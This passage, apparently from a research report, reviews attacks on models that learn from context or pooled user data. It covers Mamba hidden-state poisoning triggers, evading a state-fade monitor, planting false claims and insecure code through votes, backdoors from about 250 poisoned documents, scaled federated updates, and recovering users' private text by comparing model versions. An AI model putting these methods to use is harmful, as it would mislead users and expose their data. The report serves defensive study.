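Judging whether the threshold works as a filter would also require the scores of ordinary chat messages, and no such distribution seems to be public. Hu and colleagues saved many training steps with this rule, which suggests that most of their specialist questions fell below the threshold. If ordinary chat messages did too, the service would be training mainly on the attacker's text. However, Feng and colleagues average the loss over the whole formatted message, including fixed tokens that the chat format adds, and these change the average most in short messages. Their scores may therefore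 not be comparable with those of Hu and colleagues.

The second comparison comes from the analogy attack, whose messages repeated one instruction. Depending on the model, their median score fell from 3.1–3.9 at the second update to 1.5–2.0 at the fourth. That test ran with the threshold at 0, but with a threshold of 3 the service would have skipped more than half of the fourth updates. The threshold therefore screens out repetition, and an attacker can get past it by varying the wording. *MemPoison* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that select which notes to keep as text.

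Surprise can also be a poor guide to what a memory stores. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) examined a small model that trains on its context and copies the most surprising tokens into a separate cache. A token is copied if its loss exceeds a running threshold, set at the 95th percentile of losses. The paper retracts its first version, which reported large gains in recall because an indexing error let the models copy an answer already in their input. With this error, a model scored 100 per cent even when the text it had to search did not contain the answer.

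With the error fixed, Swamynathan hid a string of digits in long texts and checked how much of it the cache held when the question came. The cache held 0 to 1 per cent of the digits when they were a tenth of the way into the text, and 49 to 66 per cent when they were in the middle of texts of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. At the start of a text, the fast weights have not yet adapted to anything, so every token has a high loss and none stands out. Later, ordinary text is easier to predict, and the loss on the digits exceeds the threshold.

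This bias matters for security as well as recall, because position often depends on who is writing. A user's instructions tend to come first, and a contract or web page that the user pastes in comes later, so the gate would tend to skip the instructions and store the third party's text. An attacker might also manipulate the threshold, which follows recent losses. A passage of nonsense would raise it, and true facts that came next might then not be stored. The cache has a fixed size, so nonsense could also push out earlier entries. These attacks follow from the design, but Swamynathan did not try them.

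The evidence is also limited to one training run of a model with 15.8 million parameters. Even when Swamynathan forced the digits into the cache, no model returned the whole string in any of its 450 trials, and accuracy per digit reached at most about 17 per cent, against 10 per cent for guessing. An attacker's text in this cache would probably have had just as little effect. Swamynathan suggests that the bias extends to Titans, but nobody has measured it there. A Titans memory has no percentile threshold and writes in proportion to its error, so early text might produce larger writes, unless the learned gates compensate.

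Surprise gates can work well under better conditions. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, attached a surprise detector to a frozen image model. The detector scored between 0.93 and 1.0 at ranking unfamiliar kinds of picture above familiar ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a gate this good at detecting novelty still admits new falsehoods as readily as new truths. Mouchon's second system, which answers questions about pictures, stores a user's explanation of an unfamiliar object after a single telling. The explanation then overrides the model's own knowledge, so users can correct errors such as a landmark's altitude. A user could presumably introduce a wrong altitude the same way. The system keeps these explanations in a separate store and doesn't change the model's weights, so a provider could at least find the false entry.

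### Displacing earlier text

The best evidence on displacement comes from Mamba, a family of language models that process text with a recurrent state instead of attention. The state is a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates at every token:

hₜ = Āₜ hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ xₜ, with Āₜ = exp(Δₜ A)

Here hₜ is the state, xₜ represents the current token, and A holds fixed negative numbers. The model computes the step size Δₜ > 0 from the token. For a single entry of the state with A = −1, the update keeps a share r = e^(−Δ) of the old value and adds 1 − r times the token's contribution. A step size of 0.01 keeps 99 per cent of the old value. A step size of 1 keeps 37 per cent, and six tokens in a row with that step size leave 0.25 per cent.

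The Titans update similarly keeps a share of the old memory and adds something new, and the input influences both amounts. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) treats the recurrent state as the parameter that the model adapts and each update as one training step. *Memoir* (2026) cites an earlier result that linear attention, a variant of attention that takes less compute, can be written as a program that updates fast weights.

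These differences limit what experiments on Mamba can show about Titans. The size of a Mamba write does not depend on how badly the state predicted the token, so the experiments provide little evidence about surprise-driven writes. In Mamba, one step size sets both how much the model forgets and how much it stores, so a strong write necessarily erases older content. Titans has separate gates for the two, so a strong write can leave older content in place. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also warns against conflating recurrent state with explicit memory, and counts a design as explicit memory only if it has a distinct store that updates itself.

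*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies short phrases, called triggers, that make the model lose what it processed earlier. It proves that if each token in a trigger keeps at most a share ρ of the state, L tokens keep at most ρ^L. For example, if ρ is 0.5 and the old state is ten times as large as the biggest contribution a single token can make, what remains of the old state after four tokens is smaller than that contribution. The proof only limits the size of the remainder, and even a small remainder can carry information.

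The researchers first searched for six-token triggers that left the model's first layer in nearly the same state whether or not an informative text came before them. The best trigger reached a similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction. The researchers then used the RoBench-25 benchmark to test whether models lost usable information. Each prompt contains the summary of a recent research paper, a trigger, up to six unrelated summaries, and true-or-false questions about the first summary. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect answers. The seven triggers in the main test were plain sentences that anyone could type.

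The table gives scores for prompts that also reminded the model to remember the first summary. The hybrid models combine Mamba layers with some attention layers. Instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow requests.

| Model | Design | Instruction-tuned | No trigger | Average with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | Recurrent | No | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | Recurrent | No | 0.12 | 0.13 |
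| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Attention | No | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | Attention | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jamba, 52 billion | Hybrid | Yes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Nemotron, 30 billion | Hybrid | Yes | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Only the original Mamba clearly got worse. Without the reminder, its score fell by 62 per cent, though its plain accuracy fell only from about 62 to 55 per cent. Five of the seven triggers had a statistically significant effect. Pythia's performance was too close to chance to show a loss. SmolLM3's results show that a capable attention model can withstand the triggers, but it had been instruction-tuned and Mamba had not. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size for a fair comparison, so the table can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

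A control tested another explanation, that Mamba was obeying a request to forget. The most effective trigger in a wider search imitated a finished answer stating that the model had deleted the earlier content, and it lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. When the claim was changed to say that the model had kept the content, the drop was 5.4 points. Most of the effect therefore came from imitating an answer, whatever the answer claimed. The researchers excluded 38 of the 146 triggers because they made the test program cut off the first letter of each reply, so that a correct "True" counted as wrong.

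Mamba-2 was more resistant to the original seven triggers, but a search guided by another language model found 37 triggers out of 95 that reduced its score to zero. Mamba-2's accuracy fell from about 56 per cent to 46 per cent. The search picked the best of many attempts on the same test, which tends to exaggerate such differences.

According to the paper's abstract, Jamba "collapses" under some triggers whereas pure attention models do not. The plain sentences had almost no effect on Jamba. The trigger that brought it to zero contained the special end-of-document token, and it also brought Pythia, a pure attention model, to zero. Instruction-tuned attention models and Nemotron resisted this trigger. Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that the failure is probably not specific to recurrent state.

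The evidence for a weakness in Jamba's recurrent memory comes from prompt injection. Injected instructions succeeded against Jamba at a rate of 0.49, which rose to 0.74 when the attacker added a prefix combining several standard tricks. The same prefix raised the rate from 0.40 to 0.51 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 on a 70-billion-parameter one. But one of the tricks, an imitated answer, on its own raised the rate by about 46 per cent on both Jamba and the larger Llama, which weakens the argument because Llama has no recurrent memory. The full prefix lowered the larger Llama's rate because it also included an instruction to ignore earlier text, which seems to have undermined the injection too.

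Overwriting the first layer's state was also not enough to cause the failure. Most triggers that an automatic search had optimised to overwrite it did less damage than the plain sentences. The size of the signal leaving the 29th layer predicted the damage much better, and its correlation with the benchmark score across triggers was −0.97. In later work, the same group trained a classifier on the signals between layers to flag poisoned documents. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, was 99.3 per cent in a test on résumés and 91.6 per cent when the triggers had a new structure.

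### Monitoring how fast the state fades

A provider running a recurrent model can measure how much of its state it keeps from one token to the next, and watch for sudden drops. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) does this by monitoring the spectral radius of Āₜ, the matrix that carries the state between tokens. In Mamba, the radius is the largest share that any part of the state keeps at each token. At 0.98, half of the slowest-fading part remains after 34 tokens. At 0.32, only about 0.001 per cent remains after ten. With full access to a 130-million-parameter Mamba, Bonetto searched for inputs that lowered the radius from 0.98 to 0.32, and accuracy on a recall task fell from 72.3 to 19.8 per cent.

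The simplest version of the monitor uses the radius in one layer, while the fuller version trains a small classifier on readings from all 24 layers. Attacks made up half of the inputs in the main test. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and all other results as percentages.

| Layers monitored | What the attacker does | Attacks caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Does not know of the monitor | 70 | 67 | 0.619 |
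| One | Stays near the alarm threshold | 30 | 32 | 0.370 |
| All 24 | Does not know of the monitor | 98 | 6 | 0.961 |
| All 24 | Stays near the alarm threshold | 96 | 6 | 0.950 |
| All 24 | Imitates normal readings across layers | 80 | 10 | 0.842 |

The one-layer monitor scores below 0.667, which is what a monitor would score by flagging every input in a balanced test. The full version performs much better, even against an attacker who knows how it works, but it slows the model by about 15 per cent.

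It is less certain what the classifier detects. Bonetto says later tests on larger models followed the same protocol as the main one, with Wikipedia text as the harmless inputs and word-shuffled text as the attacks. If the main test also used shuffled text, the 0.961 may measure how well the classifier recognises scrambled prose. In the later tests, the average radius of harmless and attack inputs differed by less than 0.001, far smaller than the fall from 0.98 to 0.32. A control on GPT-2, an attention model, was inconclusive because a classifier that used only the words also separated the two groups perfectly.

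Bonetto proves that the monitor catches every attack that destroys memory, assuming that any such attack must lower the radius. He acknowledges that this assumption is unproven, since an attacker might corrupt part of the state while leaving the radius high. The direct experiment on this point is hard to interpret. Capping the radius at 0.99 in every layer cut accuracy on a recall task from 100 per cent to zero, but the unmodified model works well with an average radius of 0.98, so the cap itself may have damaged the model.

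In a Titans memory, the nearest equivalent would be to log the forgetting gate, although momentum makes the gate's value a poor predictor of how long a write lasts.

### Making the effect last

The case against surprise-driven memory is weakest on persistence. Mamba's state starts at zero for each new text, so hidden-state poisoning ends with the context that contains it. Titans-type memories are normally cleared too. *ATLAS* (2025), which develops the Titans approach, uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" because typically nothing the memory learned carries over to an unrelated text once it is cleared. *Memoir* likewise keeps a separate fast memory for each input and shares only the slow weights.

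Within one context, later text also erodes an attacker's write. Mouchon argues that any memory made of continually updated weights loses whatever it stops rewriting. In his experiments, an image classifier learned 1,000 classes in 50 stages. It kept about 84 per cent accuracy on the oldest classes when it rehearsed everything, 66 per cent with no rehearsal, and 41 per cent when it rehearsed only the latest five, because the recent material displaced the old. This effect could help an attacker who floods a memory to erase a user's facts, but it would also wear away a planted sentence that the attacker could not repeat.

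Learned gates may protect a memory further. Training adjusts the Titans gates to help the model predict later text. Random junk seldom helps with that, so the gates might learn to give it little weight. *Memory for Large Language Models* describes another design that gates each update by how useful the content is to the context. ATLAS measures surprise over a window of text, which should dilute the effect of a single strange token. These protections should work best against nonsense, because a plausible false sentence, such as a wrong closing time for a pharmacy, resembles the details that a useful memory has to keep. Nobody seems to have measured how trained gates treat either kind of input when it is meant to deceive.

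Resets also protect less as contexts grow. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans handles contexts of more than 2 million tokens, enough for thousands of emails or many documents from different people. If an assistant processed them all in one context, a bad write from one sender could affect answers about the others before the next reset.

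## Experiments in which one user's input changes the model for others

In most of the experiments so far, a poisoned write affected only the session or task that produced it. A write affects other users when a provider pools material from many users, trains one set of weights on it and serves those weights to everyone.

### What a service pools

An attacker's control over training depends on whether the service pools users' text, ratings or model updates. If it trains on the text of conversations, the attacker writes training examples directly. If it trains on ratings, the model writes the replies and the attacker can only vote them up or down. For example, an attacker who wants the model to tell everyone that a pharmacy closes at noon must first get it to say so. If users' devices do the training and send in updates, the attacker can send any numbers as an update.

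The provider can read pooled text and votes, but some systems that collect finished updates use cryptography so that the provider sees only their total. In image classifiers, customers' inputs can also affect each other's results through shared batch statistics, but only within the same batch.

### Votes that change what the model tells other people

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant false information in a model using only prompts and votes. Ratings look like the safest user input to pool because voters can't choose the words that the model trains on.

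Their main experiments train with a method called KTO, which learns from single votes. For each reply, let r be the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives the reply, divided by the probability that a fixed reference copy gives it. The loss is

1 − σ(f · β · (r − z))

where f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the strength of the effect, and z measures how far the model has drifted from the copy on that prompt overall. Lowering this loss makes upvoted replies more probable and downvoted replies less probable.

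The attacker can upvote a false reply only if the model produces it, and a reply that the model always produces cannot become more probable. As in the simplified model of majority-vote learning, the average push on a reply with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Hillel and colleagues exploited this by getting the model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, then rewarding the false one. The random choice worked roughly as intended, with GPT-5 producing the false statement in 43 per cent of trials and two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr, producing it in 47 and 68 per cent.

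They then trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public collection of rated replies and stood in for honest users. Afterwards they asked the model plain questions without the random choice, as another user would.

The attacker planted claims about made-up animals, false financial news, such as a 9 per cent fall in the S&P 500, and computer code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. On questions with two possible answers, the model chose the false claim about a made-up animal 5 per cent of the time before training and 51 per cent afterwards. The figure rose to 65 per cent when the attacker's prompts also contained the question that other users would later ask. For financial news, the share rose from 34 to 81 per cent. The model's scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same.

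Results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The made-up animals and the false news had no visible effect on open answers in training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40 per cent were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the planted claims appeared in 16 per cent of answers. Code was an exception, as the trained model wrote the insecure version in 60 per cent of open-ended solutions but picked it in only 53 per cent of two-way choices, close to chance. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already does sometimes than to teach it a new concept that contradicts what it knows. Ordinary code on the web often skips security checks, so the model had probably learned both versions before the attack.

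They also repeated the animal experiment with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. They describe the effect as comparable, but their figures don't support this. The planted claim gained 11 per cent over the untrained model in the multiple-choice test and appeared in 5 per cent of open answers.

The experiment simulated a feedback service and left out several features of a real one. The researchers assembled the votes by script instead of collecting them from users, and applied no filter, per-account limit or check for repeated prompts. The honest examples covered other subjects, so nobody upvoted a correct answer about the S&P 500 or downvoted the false one. The researchers didn't continue training on honest votes afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how long a planted claim would last in a model that the provider keeps updating. In most tests, the attacker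 supplied a tenth of all the votes, a larger share than any single user of a large service would have.

### Whether one user is diluted among millions

That last objection is the usual reason for thinking that pooled feedback is safe. It is correct for a service that averages finished updates. If n people each contribute one update Δᵢ, the service computes

new weights = old weights + (1/n) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

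With a thousand contributors of similar size, a hostile update moves the weights a thousandth as far as it would alone.

By contrast, a service that trains on pooled examples works through the pool in batches of a fixed size B and takes one gradient step for each batch. In one pass, each example moves the weights by η/B times its own gradient, where η is the step size. If k examples are poisoned and have roughly the same gradient g, their combined push is about k · η · g / B. This does not depend on the number of honest examples, because adding them adds more steps without shrinking the push from the poisoned ones. Honest data therefore weakens the poison only if its gradients point the other way. The expression is approximate, since gradients shrink as the model learns and optimisers such as Adam rescale them, but it explains why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their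 share of the pool.

Hillel and colleagues found this pattern with votes. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news into 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false claim 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent with no poisoned examples. They propose the same explanation, that honest feedback on other subjects is largely unrelated to the attacker's feedback and so doesn't cancel its effect.

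The largest test of the idea comes from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens across all runs. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

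The poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few to create it, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so it should have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents if their share of the training data had determined whether the attack worked.

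Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and varied the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Whether the backdoor worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples and little on the amount of harmless data. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. Fine-tuning is closer than pretraining to what a provider does when it regularly updates a finished model on user data.

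The count of 250 is limited evidence about other attacks, because the backdoors in these tests were narrow. A made-up trigger phrase hardly ever appears in honest text, so few if any honest examples train the model to respond to it differently. A false closing time for a pharmacy contradicts every honest text that gives the right one, so the attacker probably needs more examples as the number of honest ones on the same subject grows. The weak open-ended results for false news fit this reading, because the model already had some information about the S&P 500. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison.

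The planted behaviour also has to survive whatever the provider does to the model next. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The pretraining backdoors did not survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though the researchers tested this only on small models and with one training method. Other researchers have found that backdoors last longer in larger models. A backdoor also has no effect on users who never trigger it, so an attacker who wants to harm strangers must choose a phrase that those strangers will type or find another way to get the phrase into the model's input.

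### When users send in finished updates

Researchers have studied pooled updates longest in federated learning, where phones or organisations train a shared model on their own data and send the changes to a central server, which averages them. Google's keyboard app uses this method to predict the next word. Averaging should dilute any one participant's changes, and it did in a simple attack tested in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). The attacker trained on poisoned data and submitted the result in the normal way, but averaging cancelled most of the contribution and the rest soon disappeared from the shared model.

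An attacker who controls the values they submit can counteract the averaging by scaling up their change. Suppose 100 participants contribute and the attacker wants one weight to rise by 0.5. Submitting a change of 0.5 would raise the average by only 0.005, but submitting a change of 50 would raise it by 0.5. The other 99 changes partly cancel one another once the model has nearly finished learning, so the result ends up close to the model the attacker wanted.

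Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on an image classifier and on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. A single attacker, chosen for a single round of training, planted behaviour that worked almost every time immediately afterwards. The word-prediction model learned to complete certain phrases with a word the attacker chose, such as a brand name, and its accuracy on ordinary text did not fall.

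When attackers took part repeatedly and could submit altered model updates, 8 of about 80,000 participants were enough to reach 50 per cent success on the planted phrase. Attackers who could only poison data needed at least 50 times as many participants. The paper's introduction gives 400, while its results section gives 2.5 per cent, which would be about 2,000. A person typing into a chat window cannot submit an altered update, because the provider computes it.

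Scaling is less reliable in other tests. *Curse or Redemption* (2021) multiplied poisoned updates by 5 and by 10, which raised attack success only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy. Very large updates also stand out from the rest. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022) looks for the anomalies that attackers create when they try to overcome the dilution problem.

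*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a critical review with co-authors from Google Research, argues that much of this literature exaggerates the threat. Many attacks assume that up to 25 per cent of participants are hostile, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1 per cent of participants a realistic upper limit for attackers who only poison data, and 0.01 per cent for those who break into devices and alter the updates.

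With these shares, poisoned data lowered the accuracy of a model that recognises handwritten characters only from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent, even though the server took a plain average. Altered updates lowered it to 73.4 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues still call plain averaging highly robust, which is generous given that one participant in 10,000 caused a loss of 10 points. Their case is stronger for services that use simple defences, such as a cap on the size of each update. Accuracy then fell by less than 1 per cent in most settings, even when 1 per cent of participants were hostile.

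The review by Shejwalkar and colleagues covers only attacks that reduce general accuracy, not planted phrases or backdoors. Its results are therefore compatible with those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who needed 8 participants in 80,000 to plant a backdoor. That is 0.01 per cent, exactly the share the review accepts as realistic. General sabotage is probably a small risk for a large federated service that caps the size of updates, but the review is weak evidence that such a service is safe from a narrow planted behaviour.

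Recent work on language models mostly assumes, once again, that a large share of participants are hostile. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated federated training of adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with hostile participants training on harmful conversations. A judge model rated 76 per cent of the final model's replies to harmful requests as safe when every participant was honest, and 21 per cent when a fifth were hostile. Standard robust averaging methods recovered little of the loss. A fifth is a plausible hostile share in a small open project, but it is far above the realistic limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for a mass-market app.

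A backdoor attack may not require hostile participants, however. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) assume that everyone is honest but that some people train on public data that an attacker has poisoned. They spread the poisoned examples evenly across ten simulated participants who jointly trained a 7-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked more than 70 per cent of the time when 2 per cent of the examples were poisoned, and about 95 per cent of the time when at least 6 per cent were.

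Averaging offers no protection here because every update contains the same poisoned component. If ten updates each push a weight by 0.1 in the attacker's direction, their average also pushes it by 0.1. If only one does, the average push is 0.01. With the poison ratio held at 10 per cent, the backdoor succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time when one of the ten participants held poisoned data, and more than 60 per cent of the time when four did. Because the experiment had only ten participants, it can't show how many would need to hold poisoned data for the backdoor to succeed among millions.

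### What makes spread more or less likely

**Training frequency.** A provider that retrains every day can spread a planted claim to all its users by the next morning, which lets the attacker check the result and try again. Frequent training on honest data also weakens the claim, at a speed that depends on its subject. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiments, even a weak backdoor lasted for more than 20 further rounds of training. Backdoors tied to common phrases faded faster than those tied to rare ones, probably because honest participants also typed the common phrases. In that model, 94 per cent of the weights represent individual words, and each participant updates only the weights for words in their own text, so honest participants seldom overwrite the attacker's changes to rare words. For the same reason, a false claim about a small pharmacy could last longer than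 one about a national chain.

If a provider caps how much each account contributes to training, an attack that needs many poisoned examples also needs many accounts. With a cap of five votes per account, the 100 poisoned votes in the most diluted test by Hillel and colleagues would take 20 accounts, and the 5,000 votes behind the 16 per cent result would take 1,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting how much data each participant contributes was highly effective against poisoned data in federated learning, without elaborate filtering. A cap does less against the attack that Zhao and colleagues describe, because the poison arrives through the accounts of many honest users, for example when thousands of people paste in the same doctored web page.

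Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs an attacker about 25 dollars. At their realistic limit of 0.01 per cent of a billion installations, the attacker would need 100,000 phones, or 2.5 million dollars before paying anyone to operate them. They also assume that the service already blocks fake accounts on a large scale. An attacker who only needs to vote on chatbot replies doesn't have to break into a device, and 20 accounts may cost almost nothing, so the expense that protects federated keyboards won't protect chat feedback unless the provider makes accounts hard to create or gives votes from new accounts little weight.

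**Provider checks before release.** A provider can test a newly trained model before serving it to everyone. General benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues ran a backdoored model through eight standard tests, and it scored within about one percentage point of the clean model on each. A better check would be to ask the old and new models about subjects that attracted unusual numbers of votes and compare their answers.

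Some answers also need closer checking than others. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used data poisoning to try to make models give 100 pictures of aeroplanes each of nine wrong labels. The average success rate was 79 per cent, but 59 per cent of the attacks worked in every trial and 17 per cent worked in fewer than two trials out of five. The easiest targets were pictures that a clean model classified inconsistently during training. If chat models behave similarly, a provider could first check questions that the old model answers inconsistently, such as those about the opening hours of a shop that rarely appears in its training data.

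## Experiments on whether updated weights reveal what users wrote

An attacker can also use writes to get information out of a model. Suppose Anna Reed tells an assistant that she collects insulin on Mill Road, and the service trains a shared model on the conversation. The training makes the model slightly more likely to produce her sentence for any user. Another user could type "Anna Reed collects" and see whether the model completes the sentence. An attacker who already suspects the whole sentence could test whether the model gives it unusually high probability. Someone who kept last week's version of the model could search for sentences that have become more probable since.

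### Recalling a planted secret

Researchers usually measure direct recall with canaries, made-up secrets that they add to the training data and then try to extract from the trained model. A recovered canary proves that the model can leak, but it is uncertain evidence about other records, according to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026). The paper highlights how the training input represents the secret, from a verbatim copy to a blank, and recommends tests with the secret visible, hidden and substituted. How the secret is represented matters for chat data, where a user may mention an illness once and the assistant may then repeat it in every reply.

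A recall test must also rule out the possibility that the model is repeating text from the current conversation. In *PrivDrift*, Maldonado Romero (2026) placed secrets in 1,000 scripted dialogues, changed the subject, and then tried to elicit the secrets. Three models revealed them in 38.7 to 54.6 per cent of dialogues, although none had been trained on the text. Further turns on other subjects did not reliably reduce the leakage. A test of the weights must therefore use a new conversation under another account, and put the same questions to a control model with frozen weights to show how often a model guesses correctly.

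Nobody seems to have published a test of whether updated weights reveal what users wrote in a language model that keeps learning from many users, though this report may have missed a recent study. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) lists leakage through incremental updates as a problem for future research. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) concerns a related problem, in which attackers use poisoning aimed at a topic to extract proprietary data from crowdsourced training. Most of the evidence on leakage between users therefore comes from models that researchers trained once or twice on a fixed dataset.

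### Testing whether a text was in the training data

In *membership inference*, an attacker who already has a text tries to determine whether the model trained on it. This can reveal sensitive information even though the attacker learns no new text. For example, if a clinic trained a model on its patients' letters, confirming that a letter was in the training set identifies a patient.

A model usually predicts text it was trained on better than similar new text, so the simplest test of whether a text was in the training data uses the model's loss on it. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, applied 15 versions of this test to LoRA adapters, which earlier work had suggested were safe because they contain so few parameters. The researchers trained adapters for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with three passes through 8,000 to 10,000 items, then tried to tell 512 of those items from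 512 new ones.

The experiments score each attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training item above a random new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The strongest attack on this model uses only the words the model found least probable in each text, because common words are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. In the columns marked "with base", the attacker also scored the text with the public base model and used the difference between the two scores.

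| Training data | Loss alone | Loss, with base | Strongest attack alone | Strongest attack, with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.648 | 0.705 | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Conversations with a chatbot | 0.530 | 0.583 | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.600 | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.775 |

The base model helps because it shows how hard a text was to predict before training. Without it, an ordinary sentence that the adapter never trained on can look more familiar than a strange sentence it trained on.

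An AUC of 0.72 indicates a real leak, but a test with that score is weak at finding training texts among many candidates. It might catch half of the training texts while wrongly flagging a fifth of the others. If one candidate in a hundred was in the training data, only about 2.5 per cent of the flagged texts would be training texts. The test is more useful when the attacker already has reason to suspect that a particular person's text was used.

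*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that how well a model memorises a private detail during fine-tuning depends on how often the detail appears, and that average membership scores can hide leakage concentrated in individual records.

Longer training made the attacks stronger. After ten passes through the data, the best AUC was close to 1, but by then the model was worse at predicting new text, so a careful provider would have stopped earlier. The weights of a service that takes one training step on each message may reveal less than weights trained for three full passes, though Ran and colleagues did not test this.

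Two changes to training reduced the leak with little loss in performance. One was dropout, which switches off a random share of the trainable units at each step. A dropout rate of 95 per cent lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154, while the adapter performed about as well as before. The other was to restrict which layers the adapter changes. Training only the layers that compress the signal at the end of each feed-forward block lowered the best AUC on news articles from 0.765 to 0.585, while the model's perplexity on new articles rose only from 1.098 to 1.110.

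### Comparing two versions of a model

Membership inference needs a complete candidate text. An attacker with two versions of a model can do more, because the difference between them points towards text that the attacker never had. Suppose the service trained on Anna's conversation overnight, and the attacker scores three sentences with yesterday's version and today's. These are invented average losses per token:

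| Sentence | Yesterday | Today | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Reed collects insulin on Mill Road | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Anna Reed collects parcels on Mill Road | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| The match ended in a draw | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

With today's version alone, the football sentence would look most like training data because its loss is lowest. Comparing today's version with yesterday's avoids this mistake, because the football sentence was already easy to predict, while the insulin sentence became easier overnight, with each token now about 3.3 times as probable on average (e^1.2). The parcels sentence also became easier to predict, since it shares most of its words with Anna's. An attacker who started with only her name could try different continuations and keep those whose loss fell most.

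*Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) showed that changes in the outputs of image and place classifiers after an update can reveal information about the data used for the update. The attacker sends the same 100 items to the classifier before and after the update and records how the class probabilities change, which gives 1,000 numbers for a classifier with ten classes. The attacker also builds a similar classifier, makes 10,000 differently updated copies of it, and uses them to train a second network to infer the update data from the change in output.

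When the update consisted of a single picture from CIFAR-10, this network identified the picture's class correctly 96 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. It also produced a rough version of the picture, with about half the error of a random picture from the same class. With updates of 100 pictures, it identified the most frequent class 29 per cent of the time. The 96 and 29 per cent figures are not strictly comparable, because in 100 pictures drawn evenly from ten classes the most frequent class may lead by only one or two. Salem and colleagues did not test larger updates or mix old data into them.

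Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) extended the comparison to text in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*. They score a phrase by subtracting the old version's probability for each word from the new version's and adding up the differences, so a five-word phrase can score at most 5. Their search builds phrases one word at a time and keeps those with the highest scores, so the attacker doesn't need to know any of the text beforehand.

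Researchers trained small models on up to 103 million tokens, retrained them with made-up phrases added, and ran a search to recover them. In most configurations, the planted phrase ranked first. In a recurrent model trained on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, 50 copies of a phrase that mixed common and rare words scored 3.04, while five copies scored 0.23. Five copies of a phrase made entirely of rare words scored 2.83. Surnames, drug names and street names tend to be rare words, so personal details may be easier to extract than ordinary conversation.

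They then added real messages from an internet discussion group on Middle Eastern politics. When they started the search with "Turkey", the second result was "Turkey searched an American plane", a phrase that occurred six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search of the new version alone did not rank it among the first 10,000 results. Phrases that occurred only two or three times were much harder to extract. For one that occurred twice, the search ranked the right phrase first only when given every word but the last. Something a user says once may therefore be safe from this search, at least in models as small as these.

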